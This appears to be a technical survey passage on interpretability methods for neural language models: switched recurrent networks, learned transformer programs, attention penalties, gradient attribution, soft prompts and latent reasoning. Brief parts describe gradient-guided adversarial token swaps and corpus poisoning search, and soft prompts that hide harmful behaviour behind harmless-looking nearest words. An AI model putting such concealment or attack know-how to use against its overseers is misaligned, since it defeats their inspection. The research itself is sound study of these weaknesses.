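The two tables describe a first-layer head exactly, apart from position and normalization, because the first layer receives only token vectors. With 12 heads in the first layer, the second layer receives a sum of 13 terms: the original embedding and the 12 head outputs. Each second-layer attention score multiplies two of these sums, so it has 169 terms, each with its own vocabulary table. A third-layer score has 28,561 terms. The weight of most terms also depends on where earlier heads attended, which changes from text to text.

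Multiplying an induction head's attention weights only by the embedding table leaves out the previous token that an earlier head copied in. The induction head needs this information to find the repeated pattern. Elhage and colleagues recovered the mechanism by including the earlier head's weights in the product. The resulting table had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected of a head that matches identical tokens.

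Researchers usually drop most of the terms, so they need to measure which ones matter. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues at first found only one first-layer head with a significant effect on second-layer attention. They later corrected a software error and found more connections, including those from a head that attended to several recent tokens and fed into two of the induction heads.

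Layer normalization causes a smaller problem. Researchers can build most of it into the neighbouring weights, but not the step that divides each vector by a measure of its size, because that size depends on everything in the residual stream. For the first layer, they can normalize every row of the embedding table in advance if the model adds no position vectors. In later layers, the scale differs between positions and texts, so table entries from paths through different layers aren't directly comparable.

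Feed-forward layers are the larger obstacle. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and their response to a sum of vectors generally isn't the sum of their responses to each vector. One can still tabulate how strongly each token drives each neuron in the first feed-forward layer and how each neuron in the last layer changes the output scores. But multiplying the weights on either side of the nonlinearity doesn't give a fixed table from input tokens to output tokens, because a token's effect on a neuron's output depends on what else is in the residual stream.

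## Networks built to keep each symbol readable

Nonlinear steps such as feed-forward layers make a trained network hard to read as tables, so some researchers design networks to be easier to read from the start. One design removes the nonlinear step from a recurrent network. Another restricts a transformer so that software can rewrite it as a Python program. A more recent proposal keeps an ordinary transformer and adds a penalty meant to concentrate its attention.

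### A matrix for every character

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, gave each character $c$ its own matrix $F_c$ and its own bias vector $b_c$. When character $x_t$ arrives, the hidden state becomes

$$h_t=F_{x_t}h_{t-1}+b_{x_t}$$

The network then computes the scores for the next character as $Uh_t+u$, where $U$ is the output table and $u$ is an output bias, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In an ordinary recurrent network with one-hot inputs, a character selects only a column of $W_x$, but here it also selects the matrix that transforms the previous hidden state. The update has no $\tanh$ or other nonlinearity.

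Without a nonlinearity, we can multiply out the updates. After two characters,

$$h_2=F_{x_2}\left(F_{x_1}h_0+b_{x_1}\right)+b_{x_2}=F_{x_2}F_{x_1}h_0+F_{x_2}b_{x_1}+b_{x_2}$$

and after $t$ characters,

$$h_t=F_{x_t}\cdots F_{x_1}h_0+\sum_{s=1}^{t}F_{x_t}\cdots F_{x_{s+1}}b_{x_s}$$

For the latest character, $s=t$, the product of matrices is empty, so the term is $b_{x_t}$. Multiplying each term by $U$ gives that character's contribution to every next-character score. The contributions, the term for the starting state and the output bias add up exactly to the scores, whereas ordinary networks usually need an approximation.

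In a network with one hidden unit, each matrix is a single number. Suppose the letter a halves the state and adds 2, the letter b flips its sign and adds 1, and the starting state is 4. In the text "ab", the state goes from 4 to 4 (half of 4, plus 2) and then to −3. In "ba", it goes from 4 to −3 and then to 0.5.

| Text | From the starting state | From a | From b | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
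| ab | −1 × 0.5 × 4 = −2 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 1 | −3 |
| ba | 0.5 × −1 × 4 = −2 | 2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

The letter a contributes −2 in "ab" and 2 in "ba", because a later b flips its sign. A character's contribution depends on the characters after it but not on those before it. In "ab", the 2 that a adds lowers the final state by 2 whatever the starting state. With a $\tanh$ after each step, the same 2 would lower the final state by 0.73 from a starting state of 0, but by only 0.04 from a starting state of 4.

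### Exact contributions are not unique

The sum is exact, but it includes only a character's bias as that character's contribution. In "ab", b contributes 1, although reading b moves the state from 4 to −3. The rest of that change appears in the terms for the starting state and a, because b flips their signs.

Networks that compute the same function can also have different contributions. If we add 1 to every hidden state and subtract it again at the output, the starting state becomes 5, a halves the state and adds 2.5, and b flips the sign and adds 3. For "ab", the contributions are now −2.5 from the start, −2.5 from a, 3 from b and −1 from the output. They still add up to −3, but b's contribution has tripled. The contributions, like the coordinates of an embedding, therefore depend on the particular weights and not only on the function those weights compute.

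Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that select a matrix for each symbol but have no biases. They proved that such a network can simulate any finite-state machine. For example, one hidden unit can track whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. The unit starts at 1, changes sign at every 1 in the string and stays the same at every 0. But the sum of contributions for this network has only one term, from the starting state, so no symbol has a contribution even though changing a single symbol reverses the answer.

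### "Annual revenue"

Foerster and colleagues tested their network on Text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. They measured average surprisal in bits per character, where lower is better and giving every character equal probability would score 4.75. Their main network had 216 hidden units, 27 matrices and 27 bias vectors. The figures for the other networks come from an earlier study that used the same tuning procedure.

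| Maximum number of parameters | Switched network | LSTM | Ordinary recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| 1.28 million | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

At the largest size, removing the nonlinearity from the update did not worsen the score. Having a separate matrix for each character made this possible. A fully linear network that used the same matrix for every character scored 3.1 at any size, and adding a nonlinear output stage improved this only to 2.15. With one shared matrix, a character's contribution depends only on which character it is and how long ago it occurred, so later characters can't change its effect.

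Foerster and colleagues used the contributions to explain a prediction in the phrase "annual revenue". After "reve", the next letter could be n, as in "revenue", or r, as in "reverse". The contributions from "reve" alone favoured r, but adding those from "annual" made n more likely. Because the contributions are additive, the researchers could also combine those from a word's letters into one term for the whole word. In one passage, "was" and "higher" both contributed strongly to predicting the letters of "than".

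On average, contributions faded quickly over about ten characters and more slowly after that. When the researchers limited how many past characters could contribute, predictions improved rapidly as the limit rose to ten and then levelled off.

The network also learned to group characters during training, although its input only identifies each one. The bias vectors of vowels resembled one another, as did those of consonants, while the vector for the space resembled neither group. This grouping was in the 27 dimensions of the hidden state that the output table uses, which suggests that it reflects which letters tend to follow each character. In the other 189 dimensions, the length of a bias vector was strongly related to how common the character was.

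The researchers could separate these two sets of dimensions because, without a nonlinearity, they were free to change the axes of the hidden state.

They applied this most fully to a network of 35 hidden units that counted how deeply two types of bracket were nested, up to a depth of five. They used linear regression to find axes along which the state became a set of one-hot counters. In these axes, the matrix for an opening square bracket raised the square-bracket counter by one, up to a maximum of five, and left the other counter unchanged. Eleven of the 35 dimensions had no noticeable effect. The one-hot form came from the researchers' choice of axes, which they picked to show the counts. But changing the axes doesn't alter what the network computes, so the network did keep those counts. They didn't explain the network trained on Wikipedia as completely.

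### The cost of a larger vocabulary

A network with $V$ characters and $H$ hidden units needs $V$ matrices with $H^2$ entries each. Including the biases, output table and starting state, the total is

$$V(H+1)^2+H$$

For 27 characters and 216 hidden units, this gives the network's 1,271,619 parameters. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network with 216 hidden units would have about 2.4 billion parameters, and one with 768 hidden units would have about 30 billion.

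Foerster and colleagues saw this drawback when they used pairs of characters as tokens, which raised the vocabulary from 27 to 729. Under the formula, a network with about 1.3 million parameters can have only 41 hidden units. The network scored 3.55 bits per pair, compared with 3.4 for an LSTM with the same number of parameters.

On the Billion Word Benchmark, a much larger and more varied text collection, the researchers gave the network only the 70 most common input symbols. It scored about 1.4 bits per character with 18 million parameters and 1.36 with 41 million. The best LSTM, with 44 million parameters, scored 1.1.

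A distributed input can reduce the number of parameters. If each token has an embedding with $d$ entries, the network can store $d$ shared matrices and build each token's matrix as a weighted sum of them. With 216 hidden units and $d=64$, the shared matrices have about 3 million parameters, and the embedding table for 50,257 tokens adds 3.2 million. A researcher can still calculate the exact matrix for any token, but training on one token now changes the matrices of others. Ebrahimi and Memisevic study this form and ways to compress it further.

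Some compressed forms lose abilities. According to Ebrahimi and Memisevic, the Mamba architecture uses diagonal matrices without negative entries, so it can't flip a sign to tell odd from even.

*Rational Recurrences* (2018) precisely described what switched networks can compute. It proved that the update of a single-layer network has the same form as a weighted finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads symbols and adds up the weights of its possible paths.

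Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) connected the design to modern language models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built tables with a row for each opening text and columns for possible next tokens after various continuations. They proved that switched networks with a small hidden state produce exactly the probability distributions whose complete table has low rank. In a range of open language models, the parts of this table they measured were close to low rank. This pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared early on, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

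A switched network might therefore approximate much of a language model's behaviour. But low rank only limits how many directions the hidden state needs, and gives no information about what any direction means. Golowich and colleagues also show that learning a switched network from text samples alone is computationally hard in the worst case.

### Transformers that turn into Python

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) used one-hot codes throughout a transformer. The design was based on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Earlier work had turned programs written by people into transformer weights, but Friedman and colleagues wanted to train a network on examples and then turn it into a program.

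For vocabularies of fewer than 100 tokens, each position starts with one fixed one-hot vector for the token and another for the position. These are two named variables, each with $k$ possible values. Every attention head reads three variables: one to compare at the current position, one to compare at other positions and one to copy. It writes the result into a new slot of its own, as in the disentangled transformer. After $L$ layers with $H$ of these heads each, the vector has

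$$(2+LH)k$$

entries. With two layers, one head per layer and ten values per variable, that is 40. The vector grows more slowly than in the disentangled transformer, because each head copies a single variable instead of everything at a position.

Each head also has a rule that pairs each possible value at the current position with one matching value. The head attends only to the nearest position with that matching value, or to the start of the text if there is none. Other heads count matches instead of copying a value. Feed-forward layers act as lookup tables that read two variables and output a third.

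Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so during training each head uses a weighted mixture of the alternatives, which a "temperature" setting gradually sharpens. After training, software keeps the most likely alternative for each choice and writes the rules as Python `if` statements, but the final classifier still adds up decimal weights to choose the answer.

In one simple task, the network received alternating letters and numbers and had to output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier. For "a1b2b2a", the correct output is 1. The network learned a program that was an induction head, and a reader can see both of its steps directly in the code. The program made no errors on the test set.

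### Categories for words

One-hot vectors are impractical here for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, because every variable would need 10,000 values. Friedman and colleagues instead described each word by several categories. In the best program for finding names in news articles, each word had four category variables with 32 values each, which allows $32^4$, or about a million, combinations. The word's vector is four one-hot vectors placed end to end. This resembles Elman's encoding of letters by named features, except that the categories are learned instead of named in advance.

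Researchers can interpret a category by listing its words. For example, one value of the fourth variable included "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", and another included "at", "In" and "Saturday". One attention head copied this variable from the previous word, and the program was more likely to label a word as a location if the previous word was in the second group.

The program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that combines missed names and false alarms, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for labelling every word with its most common tag. However, Friedman and colleagues started the word categories from pretrained GloVe vectors, in which country names are probably already similar, so the group of countries is weak evidence that the program learned this category from the news articles. Training from random categories would show how much GloVe contributed.

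The best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven small algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversing a string. Inputs had at most 8 or 16 tokens, depending on the task. When the researchers increased the length and vocabulary size to 16 on the tasks that had used 8, accuracy fell, and in the hardest case it was more than 50 percentage points below that of a standard transformer.

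The main problem seems to be training, because people can write correct programs in this format that training fails to find. For reversing strings of up to 16 tokens, programs trained from random starting weights got only about 24% of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 80.8%.

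The programs were also longer than a person would write, ranging from 160 to 892 lines even after automatic shortening. One sorting program used rules of thumb, such as checking the input for a 1 when filling the first positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues ask whether large programs would be easier to understand than ordinary transformers, and suggest treating complex ones as collections of readable features instead of a single algorithm.

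### A counting program that can't answer seven

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) audited this method in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained 2,160 models on nine tasks and checked whole answers as well as individual tokens. For some programs, they also used a theorem prover to search for inputs that produce wrong answers.

One task was to replace each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurred, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Each list had up to seven symbols, drawn from a set of six. A program answered every list in its test sample correctly, but the search found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The correct answer is 7 at every position, and the program gave 6.

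The cause was easy to find in the code. The program counted the seven 4s correctly, but the final classifier could only choose an answer from 1 to 6, because the training data contained no example with the answer 7. Only one in 46,656 random lists of seven symbols consists of a single repeated symbol, so a sample of a few thousand will usually contain none.

Lee and colleagues then tested a separate model of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs, and it failed on 42. Six of these were lists of seven identical symbols. In the other 36, a symbol occurred six times, and 6 was an available label, so the missing label explained only some of the errors. After the researchers added more training examples with high counts and retrained five models, all five answered every input correctly. They ran this check on the networks after replacing mixtures with definite choices, not on the exported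 Python code.

A correct program can choose its answer in a surprising way that its counting rule alone doesn't explain. Given seven copies of 4, one retrained program counted seven at each position and also added these counts to get 49. The count of seven alone favoured the answer 6 over 7, but the total of 49 reversed this, giving final scores of 67.8 for 7 and 54.4 for 6.

### High scores and long programs

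Scores for individual tokens can hide how rarely a program gets a whole answer right. Here are the best baseline programs for four of the tasks:

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each symbol | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |

For addition, the token score also includes filler symbols in unused positions. Changes to the training data, model size and training time raised the share of fully correct answers to 76.30%, but the resulting program still gave 31 instead of 41 for 19 + 22.

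Converting a network into code can also change its answers. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.50% of whole answers right while its heads still used mixtures. The program extracted from the same weights got only 14.16% right, even though its scoring ignored filler symbols. When a head reads from a mixture of two variables, later layers may depend on both, and keeping only the stronger one would then remove information they need. Training to the end reduced the problem but did not solve it, and that run finished with 56.12% of answers correct. An inspector should therefore test the extracted program and not rely on the original network's score.

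The frequency-ranking programs show how hard it is to understand such code as a whole. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the baseline program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position to the program's correct count of four 4s. Without that count, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4, by 15.89 to 15.80. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program returned 4. When the researchers trained a slightly larger model on different data, its program returned 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count had misleading weights in the classifier.

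Both programs had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but did not recover the full ranking method of either program.

Exhaustive checks also take much longer as inputs get longer. For a related counting task, the theorem prover took about 100 minutes to check inputs with six symbols and a start marker. With one more symbol, it hadn't finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on all 279,936 inputs instead.

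Other researchers have continued this approach. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another restricted architecture, the Discrete Transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts simple programs from transformers trained on single synthetic tasks, and often finds them in models that also work on inputs longer than those they were trained on. It leaves open whether language models contain similar programs.

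### A penalty on attention

In *Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) uses "localist" in a different sense, to describe attention concentrated on particular parts of the input. The tokens keep ordinary distributed embeddings. A "locality dial" controls a penalty on the weights that produce queries and keys, which is meant to make each token attend mainly to one relevant block of the input. Even with perfectly concentrated attention, a model could have no hidden unit that stands for a single word or idea.

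For one attention head, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\left(\|W_{Q,i}\|+\|W_{K,i}\|\right)$$

where $W_{Q,i}$ and $W_{K,i}$ are the parts of the query and key matrices that belong to block $i$, and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of the penalty. Diederich presents a theorem that a strong enough penalty makes attention concentrate on the correct block. The argument assumes that tokens in the correct block already score higher than others by an average margin $\delta$. With softmax temperature $\tau$, the theorem limits attention to a wrong block to about $e^{-\delta/\tau}$. For Diederich's suggested localist settings, $\delta=2$ and $\tau=0.1$, this is about two billionths.

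Most of that concentration follows from the assumed margin and the low temperature. The penalty can have the opposite effect. It applies to every block, including the correct one, so a strong enough penalty would push all the query and key weights to zero. Every token would then have the same score, and the head would spread its attention evenly.

In *First Experiments with Localist Language Models*, Diederich (2025) tested the idea on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model had two layers, and its blocks were windows of five consecutive tokens instead of units of meaning. It is unclear how the penalty applies to these windows, because an ordinary query matrix has a row for each embedding coordinate, not each position.

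The table gives the results for five settings, from 1 (most localist) to 0 (no penalty). Entropy measures how widely attention spreads.

| Locality setting | Attention entropy (bits) | Fidelity score | Next words correct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.36 | 5.40 | 79.4% | 8.51 |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 2.23 | 76.6% | 9.81 |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 1.61 | 84.7% | 4.65 |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 1.33 | 84.9% | 4.67 |
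| 0.0 | 7.18 | 1.07 | 84.1% | 4.66 |

Diederich recommends a penalty setting of 0.6 because it combines good predictions with more concentrated attention. But the difference in perplexity between this model and the one without a penalty is smaller than the variation between training runs. Entropy falls only from 7.18 to 7.14 bits, which is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 141 tokens instead of 145. The penalty probably did little harm to predictions because it barely changed the model's attention.

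Attention was clearly more concentrated at the most localist setting, but its entropy of 5.36 bits is still equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 41 tokens. Attention confined to one five-token block would have an entropy of at most 2.32 bits, so even this model attended beyond a single block. Its perplexity was almost twice that of the model without a penalty.

The fidelity score is meant to measure the share of attention on the correct positions, which can't exceed 1, yet every value in the table is higher. Diederich explains that the score gives some positions extra weight and adds up the results over several blocks. The extra weight depends on how much attention a position received, so the score can rise just because attention is more concentrated, even if it is on irrelevant positions.

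The predictions also need checking, because getting 84% of next words right is remarkable for a two-layer model trained on 2.1 million tokens. Its perplexity was less than 5, while the fully trained LSTM in Hoffer and colleagues' study, which used a somewhat smaller vocabulary, had a perplexity of 74.1. One possible explanation is that the model could see later words. Diederich measured attention on samples of 200 tokens. If each sample was a single sequence and tokens could attend only to themselves and earlier ones, the average attention entropy could not exceed about 6.2 bits, but most of the reported values are above 7.

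### Blocks based on meaning

In a follow-up, *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, Diederich (2025) trained GPT-2 further on a book about artificial superintelligence. This time the blocks came from the text, with a boundary wherever neighbouring tokens had dissimilar GPT-2 vectors. In the best version, the penalty was close to zero in the early layers and rose steeply in the last few. Its perplexity was 7.87, against 7.57 without a penalty. With windows of five tokens, perplexity rose to about 49.5.

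Blocks that follow the text are clearly less harmful than arbitrary windows, but the version that predicted best was also the one whose attention differed least from that of the model without a penalty. Its attention entropy was almost the same, 2.43 bits against 2.42. Its fidelity score, which here measures how closely attention followed the blocks, was 0.194, against 0.119 without a penalty and 0.509 when the penalty was equally strong in all layers. That uniform penalty raised perplexity to 9.27.

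Diederich illustrates the method with a sentence about a neural network that detects suspicious activity in a brain scan and triggers a safety alert. In the last layer, 58.4% of the attention from the final full stop went to "The neural network" and 5.1% to "detected suspicious activity". The model was only predicting the next token, though Diederich interprets the result as the model basing a safety decision on the subject of the sentence. The model's attention followed the blocks more closely in the first layer (0.62), which had no penalty, than in the last (0.31), where the penalty was strongest. Repeating the measurement in GPT-2 without the penalty would show whether the method had any effect on this sentence.

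Diederich acknowledges that entropy and fidelity don't directly measure whether people can understand a model, and calls for tests in which experts examine the attention patterns. The papers describe the dial as adjustable after training, but both experiments used a separately trained model for each setting.

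## Tracing an output back to its inputs when they are words and when they are not

In the switched networks of Foerster and colleagues, researchers can calculate each character's contribution to an output exactly. For most other networks they have to estimate it, usually from gradients.

### One gradient for every possible word

Let $z$ be the output score to explain, such as that of a predicted word, and $g_t$ its gradient with respect to the embedding at position $t$. Raising entry $k$ of the one-hot vector $x_t$ slightly adds a little of row $E_k$ to that embedding, so

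$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial (x_t)_k}=E_k\cdot g_t$$

Replacing token $i$ with token $j$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The estimated effect is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

$$\Delta z\approx (E_j-E_i)\cdot g_t$$

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this estimate to find the character changes that most damage a text classifier. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap. Testing the swaps directly would take a separate forward pass for each, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. With GPT-2's vocabulary and ten positions, that would be about 500,000 passes.

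Take the earlier vectors cat = (4, 1), dog = (4, 2), eat = (1, 4) and run = (2, 4), and a small network that turns a vector $(x,y)$ into the score

$$z=x+2\max(0,y)-4\max(0,y-2)$$

If the current word is cat, the last term is zero and the gradient is (1, 2). The entry for run is then 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10.

| Word | Gradient entry | Estimated change from cat | True score | True change from cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
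| cat | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | 8 | +2 | 8 | +2 |
| eat | 9 | +3 | 1 | −5 |
| run | 10 | +4 | 2 | −4 |

The estimate is exact for *dog* but has the wrong sign for *eat* and *run*. The hidden unit that produces the last term is off for *cat*, so it doesn't affect the gradient at *cat*, but *eat* and *run* turn it on.

Such errors are common in real models. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time. Search methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient therefore use the gradient only to shortlist swaps. They then run the model on each candidate and keep the best one, as *ADAPT* (2026) describes.

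### Scores for words and for coordinates

The gradient entry for the word actually present, $E_i\cdot g_t$, is a common attribution score called "input times gradient". It estimates how much the output would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero, not if another word replaced it. For cat, the score is 6, with 4 from the first coordinate and 2 from the second.

An invertible change of axes can alter each coordinate's contribution, but not their total. For example, replacing each vector $(x,y)$ by $(x,6x+4y)$ and adjusting the next weights, as before, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Cat becomes (4, 28) and the gradient becomes (−2, 0.5). The two coordinates now contribute −8 and 14, which still add up to 6. An inspector can therefore report that cat raised the score, but not that its first coordinate did.

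Swap estimates also stay the same if we add the same vector $c$ to every row of the table and have the next layer subtract it. Each word's own score changes by $c\cdot g_t$, so the difference between two words' scores does not change.

### Integrated gradients and the vectors between words

A gradient describes only small changes, and it can be close to zero when the output has levelled off, even if the word matters a great deal. Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $b$ to the real input $v$:

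$$A_t=(v_t-b_t)\cdot\int_0^1 g_t\bigl(b+\alpha(v-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The attributions for all positions add up to $z(v)-z(b)$, the difference between the two outputs.

In the small network, the gradient at run is (1, −2), so input times gradient gives run an attribution of −6. On the path from the zero vector to run, the gradient is (1, 2) for the first half and (1, −2) for the second. The average is (1, 0), which gives run an attribution of 2. If the baseline is cat instead of the zero vector, the attribution changes sign to −4, because the network's output is 4 lower for run than for cat.

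With several words, the credit each word gets also depends on the path. Suppose the output is the product of two numbers that both go from 0 to 1. Along the straight path, each number gets half the credit. If the first number reaches 1 before the second starts to change, the second gets all the credit.

With text, nearly all of the path lies between words. The point halfway from cat to run is (3, 2.5), which is not in the table. One-hot inputs have the same problem, because the halfway point has ½ in the entries for both cat and run, and the table maps it to the same (3, 2.5). A language model is trained only on whole tokens, so its gradients at such points may have little to do with how it processes text.

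"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) recommends the all-zero vector as the baseline for text. It acknowledges that this vector isn't a valid input, but argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Evidence from recent language models weakens that argument, because their shortest embedding vectors mostly belong to tokens with little or no training.

### A comparison on six language models

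In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with input times gradient on six models. They ranked the tokens in 1,000 passages by each method, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zero vectors, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table shows this fall combined over the three percentages, so higher is better. Replacing random tokens instead gave scores between 0.18 and 0.42.

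| Model | LAMBADA, integrated | LAMBADA, input × gradient | Translation, integrated | Translation, input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

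Integrated gradients needed 20 gradient calculations per passage instead of one, but was clearly better only for Gemma 3 4B on translation. To find out why, the researchers looked at the gradients along the path in one example. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The averaged scores hid the influence of "Columbia", the word that mattered most to the prediction.

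The size of the disadvantage is less certain. When the researchers replaced tokens with padding instead of zero vectors, the gap for Gemma 3 1B on LAMBADA nearly disappeared (0.81 against 0.80), while the gap for Llama 3.2 3B grew from 0.43 to 0.55. They also scored each token by the length of the vector formed by its coordinate terms, instead of by the sum of those terms. That length ignores signs and depends on the axes. For "cat", it is 4.5 with the original axes and 16.1 with the new ones.

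### Choosing a better baseline or path

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues tested only the zero baseline. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared baselines made of zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the average embedding. They used a version of the language model RoBERTa that rates how goal-directed a text is, and checked on four datasets whether removing the top-ranked words changed the rating. The choice of baseline had only a weak effect on this test, although mask tokens were consistently the worst. The four baselines could still give individual words different scores, since the scores have to add up to a different total whenever the baseline's own rating differs.

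The same study found that the numerical error of the averaging levelled off at about 300 steps, so the 20 steps in the six-model comparison may have been too few.

Another option is to train the model on its baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that learns to fill in masked tokens. Its training masks anywhere from none to all of a text's tokens, so it includes fully masked text. RoBERTa's training masked only a small share of the tokens at a time, which may be why an all-mask baseline did badly there. Even when a model has trained on its baseline, a straight path from a mask to a word still passes through vectors that stand for no token.

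Other researchers have changed the path. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) keeps the intermediate points close to real words, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) spaces points evenly along the line and then moves each one to a nearby word. Aghababaei and colleagues left the 2021 method out of their tests because it is slow and had shown no consistent improvement on RoBERTa. Even when every point on the path is a real word, the words together can form a sentence that nobody would write. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes a similar problem in genetic data, where a path can use a valid value at every position and still produce a combination that nobody has.

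### Prompts that are not words

Tracing an output back to its inputs does not always lead to words. In prompt tuning, developers freeze a language model and train a "soft" prompt, a sequence of vectors placed before the model's input, so that the model performs a task such as rating film reviews. An attribution score for one of these vectors can't be assigned to a word.

Labeling each vector with its nearest token can give the same label to vectors with different scores. In the small network, the vectors (2, 3) and (2, 6) are both closer to *run* than to any other word, but their scores are 4 and −2.

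Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far this can go in GPT-2 Large. They trained prompts both to perform one of five classification tasks and to stay close to the embeddings of an irrelevant text. They used 62 irrelevant texts, made up of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length only to perform the task.

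| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt near irrelevant text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer to a question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one prompt, a model sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although the words nearest the prompt were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, it rated film reviews, although the nearest words were computer code. Training prompts to stay near a correct description of their task reduced accuracy about as much as training them to stay near irrelevant text. The loss shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

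Khashabi and colleagues explain that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, and that a deep network can respond very differently to vectors that are close together. They warn that a company could hide a harmful prompt by using one whose nearest words are harmless.

These prompts were designed to be misleading, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary soft prompts have misleading neighbours. But according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), the tokens nearest to ordinary soft prompts are usually gibberish, and using those tokens as the prompt instead loses all of the improvement.

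Later methods use a model to describe the prompt in words. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had a model do this from its own internal representations of the prompt. The descriptions were often accurate, and they became more faithful as the prompt's performance on its task improved. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into sentences. When used as prompts, these sentences kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. The translations therefore contain relevant information about the task but leave out most of what made the soft prompts work.

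### Hidden vectors fed back as inputs

Many language models reason by writing intermediate steps. After each step of computation, the model chooses a token, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. Latent reasoning models skip the choice and feed the final hidden vector back in as the next input, sometimes after a further transformation:

$$v_{t+1}=f(h_t)$$

Two widely studied versions are Coconut, which gradually replaces written steps with hidden vectors during training, and CODI, which learns to match a model that writes out its steps.

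When a model passes hidden vectors from one step to the next instead of tokens, an inspector loses the written record and the ability to list the alternatives at each step. Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens conveys at most 15.6 bits of information, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers could in principle convey 12,288. But gradients can flow from the answer back through the hidden vectors to the words of the question, whereas choosing a token interrupts them.

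The usual way to decode such a vector is the "logit lens", which multiplies it by the output table and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) applied this to Coconut and CODI on school arithmetic. One problem asked how long it takes to finish 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for Coconut's hidden vectors included 30, 40 and 70, the two products and their sum.

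Across four models, a complete set of expected steps appeared among the top ten tokens for 65% to 93% of correct answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones. Steps from unrelated problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time. For these figures, the search could take numbers from the question. When it could not, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, because their vectors mostly contained results and not the numbers that produced them.

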